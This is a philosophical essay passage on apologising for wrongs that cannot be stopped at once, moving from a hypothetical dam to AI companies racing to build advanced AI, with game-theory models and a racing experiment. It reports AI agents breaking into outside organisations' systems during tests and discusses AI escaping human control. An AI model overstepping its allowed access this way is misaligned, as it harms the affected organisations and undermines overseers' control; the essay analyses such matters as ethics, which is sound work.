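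The company can still give a detailed account of what it did, but it now needs to include the present danger too. If it admits only that it hid a survey ten years ago, people in the town may not realise that they are at risk tonight. It can also accept blame without reservation, because having a good reason to keep the dam now does not excuse hiding the survey.

Promising not to repeat the wrong is more complicated, because the company can't promise to stop endangering the town at once. The most it can offer is a date by which it will stop, and an account of what would have to happen for it to stop sooner. It can also promise never to hide another survey, and can start keeping that promise immediately by publishing the ones it has.

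The company can begin to make amends but can't complete them while the danger continues. If it only pays the town a yearly sum, the payments may look like rent. Vives-Gabriel and colleagues note that people who receive legal damages may suspect a company of treating the damages as a cost of doing business, especially when it makes more from the practice than it risks losing in court. The company could reduce that suspicion by agreeing to payments that rise steeply if it misses its deadline.

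So by Smith's standard the company can't finish apologising until the reservoir is empty, but that is no reason to wait four years to start. Helmreich points out that an apology can be wrongfully late, and here the delay would also leave people living below a dam they believed was safe.

### Sorry for starting and sorry for continuing

The company may need to say three things to the town:

- "We hid a survey from you and built this dam on bad rock."
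- "We are sorry that you will have to live below it for another four years."
- "Emptying it faster would put you in more danger."

An apology for having started something shouldn't include a defence of carrying on, however good that defence is. Suppose a spokesman says that his company regrets building a dam but half a million people need the water. He is using a reason for keeping the dam as if it were a reason for building it, when those people depend on the reservoir only because the company built it.

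Whether the company should also apologise for continuing depends partly on whether continuing is wrong. Rodin, who thought the man at the window still wrongs his victim by holding on, would presumably say it is. Hill could say the company acts rightly by keeping the water in, provided nothing safer is available. Even then, it might have something to apologise for. Helmreich (2013) argues in his dissertation, *More than Words*, that saying sorry makes a moral difference even when the speaker has caused harm blamelessly. The company may also owe money even if it acts rightly, as the hiker did for the furniture.

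An apology from someone who carries on with what they are apologising for can sound insincere. It makes sense only if they also explain what harm stopping would do. If the company believes that keeping the dam for four years is right, it should say so and give its reasons, and not call the decision wrong in order to sound humble.

One way to test those reasons is to ask what someone with no past to defend or profit to protect would do. The company's defence is sound if a public authority taking over the dam tomorrow would also keep the water in, but it is an excuse if the authority would start draining the reservoir next week. The defence will also stop being valid once the pipeline opens, and the company should say in advance that it will stop relying on it then.

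Some evidence suggests that apologising only for people's present troubles backfires. Smith cites an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt, who asked people whether they would accept a settlement offer. When the other side had accepted responsibility, 73 per cent were inclined to accept, compared with 52 per cent when there was no apology and 35 per cent when the apology was partial. Many more people were also unsure after a partial apology. The experiment measured willingness to settle, so it doesn't show what people deserve to hear. Still, a company that wants to settle might do better to say nothing than to say only that it is sorry for the worry.

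### Signs that the apology is sincere

A victim's acceptance of an apology is weak evidence that the wrongdoer means it. Hamlet wrongly thought Claudius was repenting because he saw him kneeling, and an emailed apology can be just as misleading. Smith describes a 2009 study by economists at Nottingham in which customers received apologies they should have recognised as insincere. Even so, 45 per cent of those with a complaint withdrew it after an electronic apology, compared with 23 per cent of those offered cash to do so.

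Claudius suggests a better sign, which is whether the wrongdoer gives up what he gained. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) describe reparation as a costly signal, one that shows good intentions because it requires a personal sacrifice. They cite research in which people judged apologies more sincere when the wrongdoer sacrificed something to make them. Bennett (2026), in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, argues that a penitent wrongdoer normally takes on burdensome work for the victim, and that we shouldn't think of this work merely as compensation for the harm. On this view, the water company should do more than cover the town's losses.

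The company should at least give up its profits from the reservoir, but it should keep the money it needs to maintain the dam. Otherwise its penance would endanger the town. Similarly, if Claudius really had to stay on the throne to prevent a war, he could still live plainly, part from the queen and stop enjoying himself so much.

Giving up the gains doesn't prove that someone has good reasons for carrying on. An engineer who loved the dam might work for nothing to save it, and Claudius listed his ambition separately from his crown. The company could make no money from the reservoir and still be wrong, or dishonest, about how fast it can be emptied. Having hidden one survey, it can hardly expect people to trust its next one. It should give engineers it did not choose access to all its records and the power to publish their conclusions and order it to lower the water faster. The company isn't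 really accepting a check if it rules out in advance an order to drain the reservoir now.

The company should also be working to make stopping possible. If it connects a new suburb to the reservoir every year instead of building the pipeline, its claim that too many people depend on the water will grow stronger, but there will be reason to doubt its apology. Helmreich holds that a sincere apology requires a disposition to act, and it is hard to tell whether a company is disposed to stop when it can't. Building the pipeline is probably the best evidence it can give of that disposition. It is also the closest the company can come to doing what Aquinas told the priest to do, which was to remove the cause of the problem, although the priest could do so much more quickly.

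A company could do all this only because it feared prosecution. Vives-Gabriel and colleagues say that amends should be voluntary, since forced ones may do less to acknowledge the victims and may even do damage. Whether the company acts voluntarily bears on whether it is sorry, but the people living below the dam may reasonably care more about whether the water is going down.

### People at risk, and people too many to name

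Even if the dam holds for the four years and nobody drowns, the company owes the people in the town an apology for deciding on their behalf that they could live with a danger it had concealed from them. Helmreich argues that a wrong mistreats its victim in a way that goes beyond "the material harm, if any". Some of the townspeople will have material losses too, such as the family who had to sell their house cheaply after the survey came out.

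It is less clear what amends the company should make to people who lose nothing. Suppose 10,000 households live below the dam, each would lose £200,000 if it broke, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year. Each household's expected loss is £200 a year, or £2 million across the town. The company could post every household a cheque for £200. But if the dam broke, a family would have only £200 towards a loss of £200,000, and until then the company would seem to be paying for permission to endanger them.

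The company would do better to spend the £2 million on insurance that pays everyone in full, if an insurer would sell it at that price. It should also spend money on sirens and an evacuation plan, because insurance can't prevent people from drowning. And it should give the town a say now, since it didn't when it built the dam. Some people might prefer water rationing, for example, if that meant emptying the reservoir in three years.

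The company has too many victims to identify each harm separately, as Smith asks. It is also unclear who could accept its apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a village can hold a consultation and decide how to respond, whereas a nation has only elections and opinion polls. This is less of a problem on Helmreich's account, in which an apology is an offer that stays open until the victim accepts or rejects it. The company can make the offer to everyone at once and let each person decide. The mayor may welcome it, but she can't forgive the company on behalf of a man who has been lying awake since he read about the survey. The company should also let people it didn't know about come forward, such as residents who moved away before the survey came out.

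GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, says that symbolic reparations such as public apologies and memorials may be particularly appropriate when there are exceptionally many victims. That is reasonable when money can't reach everyone or can't replace what they lost. It would be a poor excuse for offering only symbols here, where a siren can protect thousands of people whose names the company doesn't know. Vives-Gabriel and colleagues report a growing consensus that symbolic and material amends belong together, because victims can dismiss money alone as a bribe, and symbolic gestures can seem insignificant if no money comes with them.

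### Organisations whose members have changed

The directors who hid the survey have all retired. One might wonder how their successors can apologise for something they didn't do, or how a company can be sorry at all. Wringe (2024) observes that the sincerity of an individual's apology seems to depend partly on the emotions that go with it, and it is hard to say what would correspond to these in a company.

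Helmreich answers that sincerity depends more on commitments and dispositions to act, which companies can have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests judging a collective apology by what follows from it, such as changed practices and compensation. It also says that a legitimate representative can apologise for what earlier members did. Cohen, in *Corporate Apologies*, argues that an act can be an apology without every feature that other apologies have. These answers seem good enough for the water company, because the townspeople don't need its chairman to weep and might trust him less if he did.

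Smith is more sceptical. According to a review of his first book on the subject, *I Was Wrong*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that groups can make categorical apologies, but that these are even rarer than those from individuals. He also warns that a collective apology can let individual wrongdoers hide their own blame. Saying only that "the company made mistakes" could do this for the three people who made them. The retired directors therefore owe the town their own apologies, and the company's statement should say who decided what, as far as it fairly can.

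The new directors may owe something even though they are innocent of the original wrong. Butt (2024) describes a "Beneficiary Pays Principle", on which innocent people can acquire duties to compensate because they have benefited, even involuntarily, from others' wrongs. This would explain why the company's present shareholders should not keep the profits from the reservoir.

But the new directors are still running the dam, so their position differs from that of people whose great-grandparents did something terrible. They can't confess to hiding the survey as if they had done it themselves, but they can answer in their own names for keeping the water in, because they renew that decision every year. If they read the survey in March and told nobody until September, they would also owe an apology for concealing it themselves.

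### Changed procedures and white doves

Natàlia Cugueró-Escofet, Marion Fortin and Miguel Ángel Canela tested how bystanders judge a company's attempts to put things right. According to IESE Insight's *3 effective remedies to restore justice*, they told 82 people on executive education courses about a woman whose employer had unjustly passed her over for promotion. Each participant then read 54 scenarios in which the company paid compensation, changed its procedures, apologised, or combined these remedies, and rated how far it had restored justice in each.

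Compensation, an apology and a change in procedures all helped, and two together worked better than one. Full compensation worked better than partial compensation, and a sincere apology worked better than an insincere one or none. It also helped if someone other than the person responsible, such as a senior manager, apologised. Changing the procedures had the largest effect. The researchers suggest that witnesses care most about preventing the next injustice.

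This is encouraging for an organisation that can't stop yet, because it can often change its procedures much sooner. The water company can't remove the dam this year, but it can prevent directors from ever hiding a survey again. The study has limits, though. Its participants were observers, not victims, and a missed promotion is much less serious than a threatened town. The scenarios also identified which apologies were sincere, whereas real victims have to judge that for themselves.

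A ceremony in Colombia shows how badly a symbolic gesture can go without an admission of wrongdoing. In September 2018, executives of Prodeco, a subsidiary of the Swiss mining company Glencore, joined the rural community of La Vereda de Estados Unidos to honour people who had lost their homes or lives in an armed conflict around the turn of the century. Vives-Gabriel and colleagues, citing earlier reports, write that Prodeco was among the parties that supported paramilitary groups to obtain land.

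The ceremony included speeches about the killings and disappearances, a play and a choir. Local children watered a flower and released white doves. Nobody explicitly connected Prodeco with the atrocities. Its president, Mark McManus, expressed solidarity with the victims but said that the company had not been in the region long enough to understand the past fully. Some victims felt that these remarks unjustly presented Prodeco as an innocent and selfless friend of the community.

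By Smith's standard, the ceremony failed at the first step, since the company gave no account of what it had done. In Walker's terms, it was closer to charity than to amends. Prodeco might have replied that it could not confess to what it did not accept or did not know, and Vives-Gabriel and colleagues admit that it is often difficult to establish exactly what happened. But a company that is unsure of its past can still say what it has been accused of, open its files and let somebody else investigate. Vives-Gabriel's team recommends that companies keep an open mind about what amends to make and give victims as much room as possible to say what would help. A ceremony with doves does little for victims who want the company to say what it did.

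## An AI company in a race it helped to start

The water company's excuse for keeping its dam was that emptying the reservoir quickly would put the town in more danger. Some AI companies give a similar excuse for building a technology that they themselves call dangerous. Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders rather than leave the lead to others who care less.

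In such a race, each company may release a system before testing it properly because it expects the others to do the same. If the system is capable enough, it might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

A company in the race faces a self-made dilemma only if it was wrong to enter and would make things worse by leaving. If it was right to enter, it has no earlier wrong to answer for, but it may still owe people something, as the hiker owed for the furniture. If leaving would make things better, it should leave.

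AI companies dispute the first condition. Their best argument is that others had already started the race, and that a company outside it has little influence over it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it wrote a safety policy in September 2023, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. It could hardly have set that example without building models itself.

Critics dispute the second condition. Their best reason is that the company treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, when the rivals may be hurrying partly because of the company. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this point mainly about countries, arguing that a country can influence whether its opponents race. If a leading company closed, its rivals would have one fewer competitor to fear, and politicians might notice that a successful business had given up a fortune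 because its product was too dangerous. The company can answer that its customers and engineers would move to its rivals. Both predictions are guesses, but suppose the company's prediction is right and that it was wrong to enter the race.

### Four, five and six per cent

Imagine that the chance of a catastrophe would have been 4 per cent if the company had never entered the race. Its first product alarmed two rivals into releasing theirs early, and the chance is now 5 per cent. If the company closed tomorrow, its engineers would go to those rivals, and the rivals would drop some safety tests they had adopted to keep up with the company. The chance would rise to 6 per cent.

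On these figures the company should stay rather than close, because the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if it stays and 6 percent if it closes. McMahan's bystander, deciding whether to pull the switch again, considers only what will happen from now on, and the company should do the same. But its conduct as a whole has added one percentage point of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. With 100 million deaths, one percentage point of risk amounts to a million expected deaths.

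The company might say that it saves a million people by staying in the race. This is true in a sense, but it helped to create the danger it is saving them from. If a man sets fire to a house with two people inside and then carries one of them out, he saves one more life than if he had run away, but his fire still kills the other person.

If the last two figures were reversed, the risk would be 6 per cent if the company stayed and 5 per cent if it left. Its excuse for staying would then fail, and it should close. Closing would still not put everything right, because the risk would be one percentage point higher than if the company had never begun.

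The company may also have a better option than closing or carrying on as before. Suppose it could lower the risk to 4.5 per cent by staying in the race, releasing its models more slowly and supporting a safety law that also bound its rivals. Carrying on as before would then be wrong, although it would still be better than closing. A company can therefore excuse a lot of wrong conduct if it compares what it does only with closing.

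Nobody can measure such risks to the nearest percentage point, and many of the people best placed to estimate them work for the companies. A director who concludes that closing would be dangerous keeps her salary and shares. She may be right, but if wishful thinking has made her estimate of the risk from staying one and a half points too low, the true figure is 6.5 per cent and the company should close. The estimate ought to come from people with no financial stake in the answer. Even if they can't tell 5 per cent from 6, the company has no excuse for ignoring precautions that would clearly make it safer.

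### What the company can still change

Aquinas would ask whether the company is keeping itself in its predicament. It chooses how fast to train and release its models. If it has paid lobbyists to fight safety laws, it can stop paying them. If a rival has proposed a joint limit and the company has refused to talk, it can agree to talks, though competition law may mean that a government has to take part. As long as it could change these things and doesn't, it is in a dilemma only in the way the unrepentant priest was, who could have escaped his by repenting.

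The company can't make its rivals stop, take back its published research, or make investors forget how much money there is in AI. In this respect it is more like the van owner on Friday night, when Ben still expects the van no matter how sorry the owner is. But a rival's decision to hurry is less fixed than a promise already made, because it may depend on what the company does next.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds a computer emulation of a human brain, called Emma, then deceives, confines and brainwashes her to make her safe and useful. OpenMind might argue that if it took the time to treat Emma decently, less ethical companies would capture the market and treat such beings worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because companies that all act on it create the competition they fear. If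 they all ignored it, the competition would ease and the excuse would no longer apply.

They admit that this may not be decisive, and it does seem to leave a gap, because one company can't make all the others ignore the excuse. But they add that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. This might be because a front runner can slow down with less harm to itself. A company with a two-year lead can spend six months on extra tests and still be ahead, while a company in fifth place might have to drop out if it did the same. A front runner that also helped to start the race has a further reason, since people who wrongly put others in danger must bear more of the burden of protecting them.

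According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, those who favour the race see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. Racing makes it more likely that the winner will lose control of its own AI or that a frightened opponent will start a war to stop it, and winning may not bring the domination each side hopes for. If these problems reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, neither side gains by racing against an opponent who holds back. Racing might still make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

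Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose. If they are right, an American company can less easily excuse itself by saying that China will build the technology anyway, though an American competitor still might.

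### Why a race is harder to stop than to avoid

The economist David Tan is less hopeful about races that have already begun. In a simplified version of the model that Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops, two players compete for a prize worth V. The winner's AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The winner can expect V − pD and the loser −pD. The difference between winning and losing is

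(V − pD) − (−pD) = V.

The catastrophe cancels out, so a worse one wouldn't give either player a reason to let the other win. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which both sides rush ahead despite an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to race before the race begins. There, both can stably hold back if the harm from AI that escapes control outweighs the advantage of going first. Together, the two models suggest how a company might do wrong by entering a race that it can't later stop by leaving. Its best chance to agree on restraint was before it entered.

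But the catastrophe cancels out only if it is equally likely no matter who wins. If the company's AI would cause one with probability p₁ and its rival's with probability p₂, the difference between winning and losing becomes V − (p₁ − p₂)D. So a careful company could have a good reason to want to win, while a careless one could have a good reason to let its rival win. The prize V also belongs to the company, so if it says that the structure of the race forces it to hurry, it is partly saying that it wants the prize.

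Even in Tan's model, making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage can stop the players from rushing. So can sharing the prize, which makes coming second less of a disaster. A company that thinks it is trapped could lobby for liability laws and promise to share the prize if it wins.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also studied how people behave in a race of this kind, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who played Unsafe. The race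 lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything she had earned. The risk rose with how often she had played it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. For example, where the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing her earnings.

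The researchers had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general willingness to take risks would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, her odds of playing Unsafe next were more than 1.8 times as high if her rival had just played Unsafe.

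Being ahead also seemed to make people more careful. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. A lead had no such effect on players who had just played Unsafe.

This is modest evidence about AI companies. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI company puts other people at risk.

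Still, the experiment makes Bradley and Saad's point easier to picture. Suppose two players each copy the other's last move. If both begin with the same move, they will repeat it until the end. When that move is Unsafe, each can truthfully say that the other is playing it too. Either player could break the pattern by playing Safe, but she would earn less in that round and fall half a step behind. An AI company that helped to start a race has a good reason to be the one that accepts this disadvantage.

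### If the company stays

Marcus would say that the company has a duty not to expose people to its products' dangers and another not to abandon them to something worse. Acting on the second does not cancel the first, so the company has reason to feel guilty even about the better choice. It can no longer follow her advice to avoid such conflicts in this race, but it can avoid starting another. If no one has yet built AI to command drones in battle, for example, a company that has learned from one race should not start a second and then cite its rivals' progress as a grievance.

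Marcus later relaxed her advice so that people could still lead full lives, but that seems a poor reason to be lenient with a company whose conflicts endanger strangers.

On Hill's view, the company acts rightly by staying in the race if the risk is 5 per cent with it and 6 per cent without it, and it has no better option, but it must still answer for having entered. If it could reduce the risk to 4.5 per cent by making a sacrifice it ought to make, it commits a new wrong by carrying on as before. Donagan would hold it responsible both for entering and for the danger it continues to create, though he need not conclude that it should close.

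Hursthouse could approve of the decision to stay without giving the company credit for it. This seems fair, because it would be strange for the company to advertise itself as humanity's protector in a race that it had made faster, just as it would be strange for the man who set fire to the house to expect praise.

Her original test, asking what a virtuous person would do, is easier to use here than in the van case, because a virtuous person who might not have founded the company could still be appointed to run it ten years later. If she would stay and slow down, that is a good reason to think the founders should too. She might deserve credit for doing so, while the founders would mostly be limiting damage they had caused.

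### What companies have said

Anthropic comes close to expressing regret about the race. In its constitution for Claude, it says "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It also says it takes full responsibility for its actions, even though competition and lack of time affect what it can do.

In Williams's terms, this is regret that things are not otherwise. Anthropic does not say it was wrong to enter the race, because it doesn't believe it was. But the wiser civilisation in this passage would need wiser companies, and Anthropic is one of those that would have to change.

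The same passage contains an apology, addressed to Claude rather than to the public. If Claude's interests matter morally and it is suffering costs because of how Anthropic made it, Anthropic apologises for whatever part it has unnecessarily played in them. The first condition is reasonable, since nobody knows whether Claude can suffer. The word "unnecessarily" gives Anthropic more room to avoid responsibility, because a company under competitive pressure can describe almost anything as necessary.

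An apology to the public would need fewer conditions, since people's interests clearly matter. A company unsure whether it was wrong to enter the race could still say, "If we made this race faster or more dangerous, we are sorry, and here is how we will find out." That would commit it to an investigation, unlike a general expression of regret.

OpenAI made a more concrete promise in its 2018 Charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. The promise directly addresses the cause of the race, because it sets out when OpenAI would stop trying to win. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. If three companies each make such a promise and each thinks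 the other two careless, all three will go on racing.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed itself to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to taking on its own.

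Its reason is that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* includes an executive's blunter remark to *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". This is the argument that 5 per cent is better than 6. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing an excuse that it thought it would probably need.

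On Donagan's view, when Anthropic promised to pause, it needed good reason to think it could keep the promise. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. In its defence, it had always said it would revise the policy. But an engineer who took a job there because of the promise, or a politician who thought a law less urgent because of it, would have some reason to feel let down.

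Anthropic did at least announce the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi thinks the company is basically giving up on hard commitments, but that breaking them officially shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. Similarly, the van owner does better to phone Ben on Friday than to let him find out on Saturday, but he still has to explain why he promised Ben the van.

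Under the new policy, Anthropic also aims to follow its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. That is a sensible offer, but it could fail in the same way as the players who copy each other. If every company promises to be careful only once the others are, one of them still has to go first. And if rivals copied Anthropic when it adopted its first policy, they may also copy it when it drops part of one.

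In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publishing reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing them in some circumstances. Outside review could help with the problem that the company has a stake in its own estimates. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, whereas the water company needed to submit to engineers it had not chosen. Anthropic also said when it announced the policy that its current models did not yet require an outside review, though it was already running trials. By the end of May 2026, it had issued three more versions of the policy.

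### Pauses and incidents in 2026

Later that year, some companies did slow down. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced a wider pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

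These pauses are evidence that a leading company can slow down without leaving the race. OpenAI was responding to the behaviour of its own systems, so the pauses don't show that it was making amends for the race itself. A company could stop for a month to repair its security and then return to the same competition.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the competition more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to control the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

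Altman's reply suggests that one company's restraint can spread, at least when it requires fairly little sacrifice. A company would show its sincerity better by giving up something it wanted, such as a profitable release, before its rivals agreed to do the same. Evaluators can tell the public how dangerous a model is, but they don't slow its development unless someone acts on what they find.

An apology for an incident is different from an apology for entering the race. If OpenAI apologises to Hugging Face, it needs to explain how its agents got out, accept blame, pay for the damage and change its tests. It can do all this and still believe it was right to build the agents. The same is true of Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

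The two apologies overlap if the race helped to cause the incident. Suppose a company skipped a week of checks because a competitor was about to release a new model. It should tell the people whose systems it damaged that it was in a hurry. If it blames only a faulty setting, it leaves out why nobody noticed the fault.

### Whom the company might owe

People harmed in incidents have the clearest claims. If the company's AI has broken into a business's network, the business can ask the company for the cost of repairs, a full account of what happened and some assurance that it won't happen again. The business doesn't need to prove that the company was wrong to enter the race, just as the dock's owners in Duluth didn't need to prove that the shipping company was wrong to send a ship there.

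The public's claim is larger but harder to satisfy. In the invented example, the company has raised everyone's risk by a percentage point, and most people never agreed to it. Insurance won't do much for them, because a bad enough catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or collect. Tan accepts that courts could not enforce liability after such an event, but thinks the prospect of it could still deter a company beforehand.

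The company therefore has to repair this wrong mainly by reducing the risk. It could give its safety research to its rivals, support laws that would cost it money, and let people outside the company help decide how fast it should develop AI. If it eventually brings the risk back from 5 per cent to 4, it will have removed the danger it added, but it will have exposed people to that danger in the meantime.

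The company may say that it is giving the public new medicines and cheaper services. Those benefits might help justify taking some risks, but they are not automatically compensation. Bradley and Saad point out that if you steal from one person, you can't repair the wrong with a generous gift to a stranger. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported a large pay rise for her. The people who get the medicines will often be those the company put at risk, but they could still complain that nobody asked for their consent.

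Rivals have a weaker claim. A competitor that cut its safety tests to keep up made its own decision, and the company hardly owes it compensation for lost profits. But the company owes its rivals a fair chance to slow down. If one of them stops to fix a dangerous fault, the company shouldn't use the delay to overtake it. It should also let its rivals verify that it keeps to any limit it asks them to accept. When it tells the public that its rivals are reckless, it should also say that it helped create the pressure to move fast.

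AI systems might have claims too, if they have interests of their own. On Bradley and Saad's view, a company couldn't make up for mistreating one version of Emma by being kind to a later one. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it has released, and it hopes to revive old models if that would do right by them. Preserving the weights keeps some repair possible while it is uncertain whether Anthropic owes these models any.

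Finally, suppose a catastrophe happens and enough people survive to demand compensation. The company raised the risk from 4 per cent to 5, so there is a one-in-five chance that the catastrophe would not have happened if the company had stayed out. If a rival's system did the damage, one could argue that the company owes a fifth of the compensation for making the race more dangerous. If the company's own system did the damage, the company would owe the full amount, but not another fifth for entering the race.
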